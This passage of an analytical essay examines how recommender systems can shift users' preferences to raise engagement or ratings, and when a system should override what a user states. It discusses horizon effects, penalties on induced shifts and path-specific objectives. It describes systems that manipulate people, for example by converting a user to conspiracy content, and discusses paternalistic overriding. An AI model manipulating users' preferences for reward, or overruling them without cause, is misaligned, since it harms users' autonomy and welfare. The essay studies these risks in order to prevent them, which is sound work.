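Philosophers have looked for the difference in how a preference came about. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster illustrates adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox's wants have shrunk, without his choosing it, to fit what he can get. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want something else. A feed could produce adaptive preferences by narrowing what it offers. If it never shows a user long documentaries, she may stop wanting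 them and sincerely report that she is satisfied.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) applies the idea to women in India who had put up with violence or unequal pay because they hadn't thought they were entitled to better. Nussbaum argues that their acceptance is a poor measure of how well they are doing, and that we should also look at what people are able to do and be. On this view, it matters whether the woman with the nightly hour can still stop at eleven when she wants to, however content she says she is. Nussbaum doesn't reject all adaptation, since a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird is probably better off.

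Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes an earlier and a later self whose wishes conflict. A young Russian nobleman plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that she might still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man and the older one can't release her from it.

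Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict between Alice and her AI assistant. She tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that and order her a burger. Like the nobleman, she gave an instruction about her later self. That is a better reason to resist the later request than an old rating of a burger would be. But people can bind themselves unwisely, and Alice may have learned something since.

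Others have proposed tests for when it is acceptable to nudge someone. Carroll and colleagues report that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person is better off in her own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that an illegitimate nudge could itself produce that approval, and suggests that the person should approve both before and after the nudge. Bob's conversion fails Pettigrew's test if we go by Bob's scores, but so does Diana's exercise.

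Pettigrew's broader theory takes a weighted average of the scores from each of a person's selves. The original Bob prefers doing nothing by 110 points a step, and the converted Bob prefers conspiracy theories by 200. Doing nothing therefore scores higher only if the original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. For Diana, nudging scores higher if her tired self gets less than about 65%. This method can give the right result in both cases, but someone must first decide how far to trust each self.

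A platform could get some of the missing information by asking users about the change itself. The person who hated her first evening of jazz might have said yes to "Would you like to explore music you may not enjoy at first?" The original Bob would presumably have refused an offer to make him a conspiracy theorist. Both rate the first item equally badly, but their answers about the change would probably differ. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express such preferences, since its reward functions don't score the move from one state of mind to another.

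### How far ahead the system plans

The system converts Bob only if it counts at least three of his ratings, so designers could prevent this by making it count fewer. The number of steps it counts is its horizon. A short horizon rules out influence that takes too long to carry out, and makes other influence not worthwhile because the system doesn't count the later gains. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where the change is permanent, a long enough horizon makes changing a person the best policy if she would then give higher ratings on average than the system could ever get from her unchanged.

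However, a short horizon, like a short test, can hide the drawbacks of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gains clicks at first but later loses users' trust, and say YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid it.

Sometimes a system scores higher by influencing a user only when its horizon, the number of steps it counts, is of medium length. In an example from the appendix, changing a person takes two steps that score −10 each. Continuing to influence her then scores 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step, while leaving her alone always scores 1 per step. Influence has the higher total if the system counts between 6 and 15 steps, and the lower total if it counts fewer or more. Designers who shortened the horizon from 30 steps to 10 to prevent influence would therefore cause it.

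A platform may also optimize over a longer horizon than its designers think. Suppose it chooses one video at a time, picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest session, including everything the user watches afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that if the platform keeps retraining on the results, under ideal conditions it will arrive at the same policy as a system that explicitly plans ahead. Optimizing for answers to a survey question such as "How likely are you to return?" could introduce a long horizon in the same way.

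### Predicting and penalising shifts

A platform could try to predict how a new recommender would change people and penalise it for doing so, instead of limiting how far the system looks ahead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to estimate each user's current preferences from records of what users saw and chose. They assume that people are more likely to choose what they value more, and use this rule to convert the estimated preferences into predicted choices. This lets them train the network on observed choices without observing preferences. To examine a new recommender before launch, they have it choose items for simulated users, use the network to predict what each user will pick and how her preferences will change, and then repeat the process.

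They then use two rough standards to decide which shifts to accept: the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop if the feed chose items at random, which they call her "natural" shifts. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores, which rate the user's choices by her current, initial and natural preferences. If a feed turns a folk listener into a techno fan, the techno scores well by her current preferences but badly by her initial ones, so the recommender gains less from the change.

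The researchers tested this only on simulated users. The table shows how much users valued what they chose, judged by each set of preferences, when the recommenders trained directly on those users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
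| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system scored highest when judged by users' current preferences and lowest when judged by the other two. It had moved people towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The short-horizon system did this too, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon system chose items that users would have valued from the start. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but the first column shows a fall of about 30%, which would be a large loss for a commercial platform.

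A real platform would have to rely on the trained network, because it can't observe users' true preferences. When the researchers trained the long-horizon recommender against the network instead, the penalty worked almost as well. The network overestimated the unpenalised version's combined score across the three sets of preferences, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still correctly ranked the penalised version higher.

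The simulated users had adaptive preferences much like the fox's: their preferences drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers also built in some preferences that made people's choices more predictable, so that the long-horizon system would gain by moving users towards them. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect and reduce a shift when there is one, but not that real recommenders cause such shifts.

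The standards are also debatable. A random feed influences people too, and if a good feed taught someone to love jazz, that change would count as a problem because a random feed wouldn't have caused it. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of harm.

### Ignoring what the system gains by changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose that the system should be indifferent to preference shifts. They call parts of the world such as a person's political beliefs "delicate", because designers can't easily say what those beliefs ought to be and a system can easily do harm by deliberately influencing them. Their proposal removes whatever the system would gain by causing such changes, rather than penalising the changes themselves.

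The system scores each action by the reward it would bring if the person's preferences developed as they would have under some default action. For Bob, the default is doing nothing, which leaves his original preferences unchanged. Every conspiracy theory then scores −100, however many the system shows him, because Bob's approval after he is converted doesn't count. If the system shows a user jazz because she already likes it, and she comes to love it more, the change doesn't affect the system's score.

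A *path-specific* objective counts only some of the routes by which an action affects the reward. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory affects his ratings directly and also by changing him, and the objective counts only the direct route. Under the formal definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. When the designers cut the path that runs through the change in Bob, the system no longer changes him on purpose, but it can still change him by accident.

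Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful, pointing out that Farquhar and colleagues' own recommender simulation suggests that many real settings aren't stable. They also group this approach with the natural-shifts objective in the table, which would still push the would-be poet into a life he dislikes.

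The method is also hard to apply over more than one step. The designers need to know how the woman with the nightly hour would rate tonight's videos if the past six months of the feed hadn't changed her, and Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone generally can't reveal this. They also need a causal model of how people change, and if the model is wrong, the system may still gain from changes the designers thought they had excluded.

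A platform can at least measure how much its feed changes people on average. It could give a random group of users a chronological feed for a year, and periodically ask all users what they want to see and how they want to spend their evenings. If the two groups' answers come to differ, and enough people in both keep answering, the difference is the effect of the personalised feed compared with the chronological one, including side effects that no incentive produced. The platform could then describe the change to people who haven't yet used the personalised feed, and ask whether they would want it to happen to them.

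## When should a user's statement prevail over the system's estimate?

Suppose the woman who watches videos for an hour each night tells her app she loves them and wants to sleep more. She has also let the app read her sleep tracker, which shows that she sleeps 40 minutes less when she watches past eleven. The system estimates that she would be better off if the videos stopped at eleven. She hasn't asked for that, and she watches the next video when it starts.

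A user's statement could prevail over the system's estimate because the user is more likely to be right about her own welfare, or because the decision is hers even if she is wrong. More accurate estimates weaken only the first reason.

### Deferring to the user

The simplest position is that the system should do what the user says. She has evidence that no tracker records, such as how the videos feel, what kind of day she has had, and whether she has to get up tomorrow. She also lives with the result, and how she spends her evening is her decision, even if the system predicts better than she does and she chooses wrongly.

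There is also a practical reason to defer to the user. A platform that earns money from viewing has a financial interest in the estimate. If it may override a user's statement whenever its own estimate differs, it can dismiss "I want to watch less" as easily as "I love these videos", and few outsiders could check the estimate.

In her case, though, deferring to what she says doesn't settle whether to play another video at eleven o'clock. She says she loves the videos, but she also says she wants to sleep. A system that claims to defer to her still has to choose which statement to act on, and a platform paid by the minute will be tempted to choose the first.

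### Trusting choices

Economists have traditionally resolved such conflicts by looking at what people choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, defend this approach because they think choices deserve respect simply as choices. They don't claim that choices reveal some deeper fact about welfare. For people who choose inconsistently, they propose a rule of "unambiguous choice", under which, roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. When her choices between two options conflict, the rule doesn't rank them.

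To apply the rule, one has to decide when two situations offer the same options. Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the time of choosing or which option is the default, which may affect a choice but shouldn't affect an outsider's evaluation of it. One test is whether the feature would change if somebody else took over the decision. If someone else chose a car for you, its colour would stay the same, so colour is part of the option, but the time at which you chose it would no longer apply, so that time is an ancillary condition.

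The test suits recommenders well because they choose the next video on the user's behalf. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as relevant to welfare, not as an ancillary condition. By the same reasoning, the woman's tiredness at eleven affects what a video is worth to her, while an autoplay countdown is an ancillary condition because it can affect only whether she watches.

Suppose the app has a record of her choices in three situations:

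| Situation | Her choice |
|---|---|
| At six in the evening, she sets a bedtime | Stop at eleven |
| At eleven, the next video starts by itself | Keep watching |
| At eleven, autoplay is off | Stop at eleven |

She chooses each option at least once, so neither is unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict between an earlier choice and a later one. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation hadn't yet affected it, while others would trust the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel say that we can't tell from the choices alone which view is right.

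Bernheim and Rangel's framework allows an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those people make in situations that confuse or manipulate them. If autoplay is such a situation, the other two choices both favor stopping at eleven, so stopping then is unambiguously better for the user. To reach the opposite verdict, the platform would have to exclude those two choices instead. Critics can demand a rigorous justification for any exclusion under the framework, and a platform that designed the disputed situation should have to meet a high standard.

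Khosrowi and Beck raise the more basic objection that behaviour on a feed may not be evidence of welfare. They argue that research on recommenders has no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare, and that it relies on old economic ideas that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. If they are right, the system's estimate can't outrank the woman's statement just because it uses more data, since we would still need an argument connecting that data to how well her life is going.

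The same is true of a million survey answers, so the critique isn't automatically a reason to favour what users say. It addresses the field's current justification for recommenders, and Khosrowi and Beck sketch a research programme to find a better one. Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require a theory of preference, but someone still has to decide which choices to exclude.

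### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, it would matter less whether a system followed their choices or their forecasts of their own happiness. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether people choose this way with 2,699 participants: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Participants considered pairs of options and said which one they thought they would choose and which one would make them happier or more satisfied. On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

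One scenario offered a job that paid $80,000 and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, or one that paid $140,000 and allowed about 6. (The student figures leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.)

| Group | Answers matched | Happier with more sleep, but would take the money | Happier with the money, but would take more sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
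| National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

Nearly everyone whose answers differed would have given up sleep even though they expected to be happier with it. A scenario with a choice between socialising and sleep is closer to late-night viewing. In that scenario, 17% of students would have socialised although they expected sleep to make them happier, and 6% would have slept although they expected socialising to make them happier.

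These people might have been giving in to temptation, or they might have cared about something besides their own happiness. Benjamin and colleagues found support for the second explanation. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped predict choices, even after accounting for expected happiness. But their contribution was modest. Among the students, expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding eleven other aspects of life raised this to 41%.

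The choices were hypothetical, and asking the same people both questions may have exaggerated the mismatch. The average gap was 7.4 percentage points when separate groups answered the two questions and 10.8 when the same people answered both. Even so, the results suggest that the woman may watch past eleven without expecting it to make her happier, and that doing so isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Considered judgements and Shah's objections

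A third position is that the system should follow what she would endorse on reflection. This relies on her own values rather than anyone else's, and it can take account of both the enjoyment and the lost sleep. It would also explain why the bedtime she set at six seems to count for more than her failure to stop the next video. But the feed may have shaped the person who reflects. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do.

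In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, Rohin Shah described three ways in which training a recommender on considered judgements could go wrong.

Shah's first concern was that a platform could afford only a few thousand examples. A model trained on them might give high scores to terrible content unlike those examples. He imagined a model that had learned to favour content encouraging people to do what they want, and so recommended posts encouraging suicide to people who were suicidal.

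A platform can reduce this risk by removing dangerous content before ranking and by collecting new judgements on whatever the model ranks highest. It could also use considered judgements to choose a few settings. A thousand thoughtful answers are too few to score a billion videos, but they could be enough to decide whether autoplay should run past eleven by default. Even with these measures, the platform could still miss a rare and serious error.

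The second concern was that the people who supply the judgements may differ from everyone else. If they disapprove of "mindless fun", people who wanted it will lose it from their feeds. Random sampling and paying people to answer both help, within the limits described earlier. Another commenter suggested mini-publics, small groups of citizens who deliberate on behalf of a wider population. Shah replied that they might help, but he had no strong reason to think so. Even a perfectly representative group would be deciding for people with different tastes. A better safeguard is to apply each person's judgement to her own feed first, and to let anyone undo a change to the common default.

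Shah's third objection, that people might lose "unvirtuous fun", is the hardest to answer because it concerns the judgements themselves. He thought people giving up a service for this reason would probably be bad, since most people he knows like these technologies or are neutral about them.

The wording of the question can help. "Was this video worthwhile?" encourages people to condemn anything silly, while "How many evenings a week would you like to spend unwinding like this?" presents fun as a legitimate use of time. The platform could then provide the feed people asked for and ask a month later whether they want to keep it. If they want the silly videos back, that is also a considered judgement, and a better informed one. The woman has said she loves the videos, so following her judgement might mean showing her the same videos but stopping earlier.

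Shah also doubted the value of changing recommenders without a specific problem to solve, because it is so hard to tell whether a change will help or harm. That is a reason to prefer narrow overrides. If a user wants more sleep and is losing 40 minutes a night, the platform can check whether an override has solved the problem. It is much harder to check whether her feed reflects her better self.

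### Acting on the estimate of welfare

The fourth position is that the system should do what is best for the user, even when she says otherwise. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Cass Sunstein treats respect for people's choices as a presumption that evidence about their welfare can rebut. People may choose ends that make their lives go worse; for example, they might die early or become seriously ill in return for something that wasn't nearly worth it.

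People also predict their own happiness badly. According to *Ecological Engineering*, they underestimate how quickly they get used to changes, so they make choices that do little for their happiness. Its example is income, which people strongly favour over other goods although more of it adds little happiness once they can meet their basic needs. It treats this preference as initial evidence that people expect money to make them happier. But some of Benjamin and colleagues' respondents would have taken the higher salary while expecting to be less happy. They may have predicted their happiness correctly and wanted the money for other reasons.

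Still, a system with records from thousands of late-night viewers might predict the effects of another hour of watching better than the woman can. If she would be glad to avoid those effects, it seems perverse to let her suffer them out of respect for her own bad forecast.

The system needs an account of what it is estimating. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* describes John, who works long hours in public service without enjoying them much, and Mary, a professional tennis player who wants to excel although she doesn't find tennis much fun. A system that maximised enjoyment would steer both of them away from what they most want to do. Bernheim warns that attempts to measure well-being directly run into serious conceptual difficulties. Vendrov and Nixon give the example of a feed that suppresses whatever makes people angry, which would also suppress justified anger, such as anger at the failure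 to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

The case for trusting a system's estimate over a user's statement is stronger when the estimate concerns one measurable effect, such as minutes of sleep, than when it concerns the user's welfare as a whole.

### Which statements a user has authority over

Whether the system should accept what a user says depends on what she is talking about.

| What the statement concerns | Example | Who is better placed to judge |
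|---|---|---|
| An experience | "I love these videos" | The user, especially soon afterwards |
| A goal | "I want to sleep more" | The user, because the goal is hers to set |
| A cause | "The videos don't affect my sleep" | The system, if it has good evidence |
| A trade-off | "The hour is worth the lost sleep" | The user, once she knows how much sleep she loses |

The woman's statements that she loves the videos and wants more sleep describe an experience and a goal, so the system has no good reason to dispute them. Its evidence is about whether watching the videos makes her lose sleep, and she has said nothing about that. She can love the videos, want more sleep and lose sleep by watching, so she and the system don't disagree. The system still lacks information about how she weighs the videos against sleep.

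Even on causes, the system's estimate may be less reliable than it seems. The 40-minute gap is between nights when she watched late and nights when she didn't, and she may watch late because she can't sleep. With her permission, the app could test this by stopping at eleven on randomly chosen nights. Suppose her nightly sleep has a standard deviation of an hour. After 30 nights, half of each kind, the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about 43 minutes, too wide to distinguish 40 minutes from zero. After 60 nights, the margin would be about 30 minutes, which would be narrow enough.

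Data from other users would narrow the margin of error only if she responds to late viewing roughly as they do. A platform that tells her how the videos affect her own sleep should disclose how much of the estimate comes from data about her own nights.

A stated goal also gives the system only limited permission to act. Another commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay imagined a recommender that detects someone watching several weight-loss videos in a row and then prompts her to go for a run, messages her running partner or closes itself. The commenter wanted users to be able to configure these responses. That control matters because watching weight-loss videos isn't a statement of a goal, and even a person who says she wants to lose weight hasn't agreed to have an app contact her friends.

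### Rules for settling a disagreement

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her agreement. Each rule for settling a disagreement between a user's statement and the system's estimate can become paternalistic at some point.

A system that weights evidence by reliability combines the user's statements with everything else it knows, as in the earlier Bayesian calculation. This is reasonable for statements about experiences and causes. If she says that the videos don't affect her sleep and 60 randomised nights suggest otherwise, her impression should count only a little. The method doesn't work for goals. If she says that she would rather watch than sleep, she is stating her goal, not giving an unreliable estimate of some other goal. A system that averages her statement with what most people want replaces her goal with a typical one, which is paternalistic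 even though the method is statistical. It is also paternalistic for designers to rate her reliability so low that nothing she says could change the result.

The second rule is to defer unless the stakes are high, which is one way to apply Sunstein's presumption. Let p be the probability that following her statement would be a mistake, and L the loss to her if it is. Let G be what she loses if the system overrules her when she was right, and K what she loses simply by being overruled. K belongs in the calculation because people value control over their lives, as Benjamin and colleagues found. The system should overrule her only if:

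pL > (1 − p)G + K

Suppose G and K are both 1, and another hour of videos would also do her 1 unit of harm if it is a mistake. The system should then never overrule her, even if it is certain she is wrong. If another user asks for advice on fasting for two weeks, and a mistake would be a hundred times as harmful, the system should decline once the probability of a mistake exceeds about 2%.

This rule openly permits paternalism in serious cases, so the danger is exaggerating how serious a case is. A platform might do this by adding up a small nightly loss over ten years while ignoring that G and K grow just as fast if the system overrules her every night. Repetition makes a case more serious only if the harm compounds, as the harm from chronic lack of sleep may.

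A third possibility is to show her the evidence and ask again. The app might display the message, "When videos stopped at eleven, you slept about 40 minutes longer, give or take 30. Would you like them to stop at eleven?" Her answer would supply the missing judgement about the trade-off, and the system should follow it either way. This rule suits a misinformed user, but it leaves room for pressure. If the app repeats the question every night until she says yes, or mentions the lost sleep but not how much she enjoys the videos, it is steering her while appearing to consult her. It should ask during the day, and ask again only if the evidence changes.

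She could also decide in advance which of her statements should prevail. For example, she might tell the app to give the bedtime she sets at six priority over a tap at eleven, but to always let her continue after a ten-minute wait. Vendrov and Nixon suggest that users describe long-term goals in plain language, such as spending more time with friends, and that the system then adjust its recommendations slightly. Letting her set the rule fits the view that the decision is hers better than the other rules do, because the system overrules her only on her own instructions. It becomes paternalism if she can't cancel the rule the next morning, or if the system treats a vague goal as permission for anything it estimates would help.

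For the woman who watches videos for an hour each night, the last two rules work best together. The app tests whether the videos reduce her sleep, shows her the result and lets her decide what should happen at eleven. The stakes are too low to justify overruling her, and the system can't learn from weighting how much she values an evening's fun compared with 40 minutes of sleep.

### Withholding a recommendation

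When a system is unsure what would benefit a user, it can also recommend nothing. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (August 2026), Uğurel and Yabe define two criteria for when it should recommend nothing. They consider recommendations of places to go, where the user has to travel before finding out whether the trip was worth it. The user's net utility is the benefit of the activity, minus the time and money spent on travel, plus a random term.

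Under the first criterion, positive utility probability, an activity passes if the probability of its net utility being at least zero is no lower than a threshold α. Under the second, regret minimisation, an activity passes if its expected regret is below a set limit. Regret is the net utility of the best activity available minus that of the recommended one. Under either criterion, the system recommends the passing activity with the highest ordinary ranking score. If none passes, it abstains, and the user chooses for herself.

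Suppose a popular restaurant across town would give a user a benefit of 5, but the trip would reduce that by 4, for an expected net utility of 1. A nearby café would give her a benefit of 3, and the trip would reduce that by only 0.5, for an expected net utility of 2.5. The system's estimate for the café is precise, but its estimate for the restaurant has a standard deviation of 2. The restaurant has a 69% chance of being worth the trip, so it passes the first criterion at a threshold of 60%, and the system will recommend it if its popularity gives it the higher score. The second criterion, with a limit of 1 on expected regret, would exclude the restaurant, because its expected regret is about 1.8. The café would remain, with an expected regret of 0.3.

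Uğurel and Yabe introduce regret as a comparison with what the user would have chosen on her own, but their formula makes the comparison with the best option available. This is a stricter standard, because the user might never have found that option herself.

The researchers tested the criteria on 250 simulated travellers in a simulated city. The recommenders learned from the travellers' feedback for 59 days, and the researchers measured the results on day 60. They repeated this with five sets of random starting conditions. For comparison, they included an "oracle" that had access to every traveller's true preferences. A trip counts as worse if the traveller did better in a matching run without recommendations.

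| System | Average net utility | Trips with negative utility | Recommendations withheld | Worse than own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | n/a |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
| Positive utility, α = 0.3 | 0.214 | 25.6% | 56.3% | 31.4% |
| Positive utility, α = 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 32.2% |
| Regret minimisation | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
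| Oracle | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender made nearly as many travellers worse off as better off (39.7% and 43.8%). Both criteria clearly improved on it, and the differences between them were small compared with the variation across runs. Uğurel and Yabe write that the filters closed about two-thirds of the gap to the oracle and reduced the proportion of harmed travellers by about 30%, but the figures in their tables give roughly half and 21%.

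Most of the improvement came from a lenient filter. With α at 0.3, the system withheld only recommendations with less than a 30% chance of doing any good, and this achieved nearly 90% of the gain seen with α at 0.6. With α at 0.9 or above, it withheld everything. If this held for real services, a platform could gain a lot by dropping its worst recommendations, without estimating anyone's welfare precisely.

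However, simulated travellers make the test easier for the system. Uğurel and Yabe wrote the formula for the travellers' welfare, so nobody could dispute what the system should estimate, and the travellers' feedback reflected that formula. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't validated the travellers' behaviour against data from real people. If the system is estimating the right thing, the results support withholding doubtful recommendations.

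On a video feed, the results of both criteria would depend on which losses the designers counted. Suppose the woman's next half-hour of videos is worth 0.3 to her and the sleep she would lose is worth 0.5. If the designers leave sleep out, the half-hour has positive utility and the system keeps playing videos. If they subtract the lost sleep, the net utility is −0.2 and the first criterion stops autoplay. The second criterion can reach the same result if the designers include going to bed among the available activities.

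A system interferes with a user less by abstaining than by overruling her, as long as it withholds only what she hasn't asked for. Switching off autoplay, for example, leaves her free to pick another video. But if the app hides a video she searches for in order to protect her sleep, it is being paternalistic, because it is refusing her request.

### People who never answer

Most users never say anything, and the rules treat them very differently.

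| Rule | Effect on someone who never answers |
|---|---|
| Weighting by reliability | The system relies on its default prior, her behaviour and other people's answers |
| Deferring unless stakes are high | She gets the default, but the system can still protect her from serious harm |
| Asking again with evidence | She may see the evidence, but nothing else changes |
| Letting the user set the rule | She gets whatever rule the platform has preselected |
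| Abstaining | The system stays unsure about her and withholds more |

Abstaining can also leave these users worse off. The estimates in Uğurel and Yabe's system are least certain for travellers who have given little feedback, so under strict thresholds it withholds the most recommendations from them. In their simulation, travellers who received no recommendations had the lowest average utility. A platform with strict thresholds could therefore provide the least useful service to the users who give the least feedback.

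If a user has said nothing, the system has no statement to overrule, but it can still interfere with what she is trying to do. A break screen at eleven interrupts her, while turning off autoplay only means she has to tap to watch another video. When the evidence comes mostly from other people, the platform should prefer the change that is easier to undo and record how many people undo it. If a user turns autoplay back on at eleven, she has made a deliberate choice, and the system should leave it on until she asks for something else.
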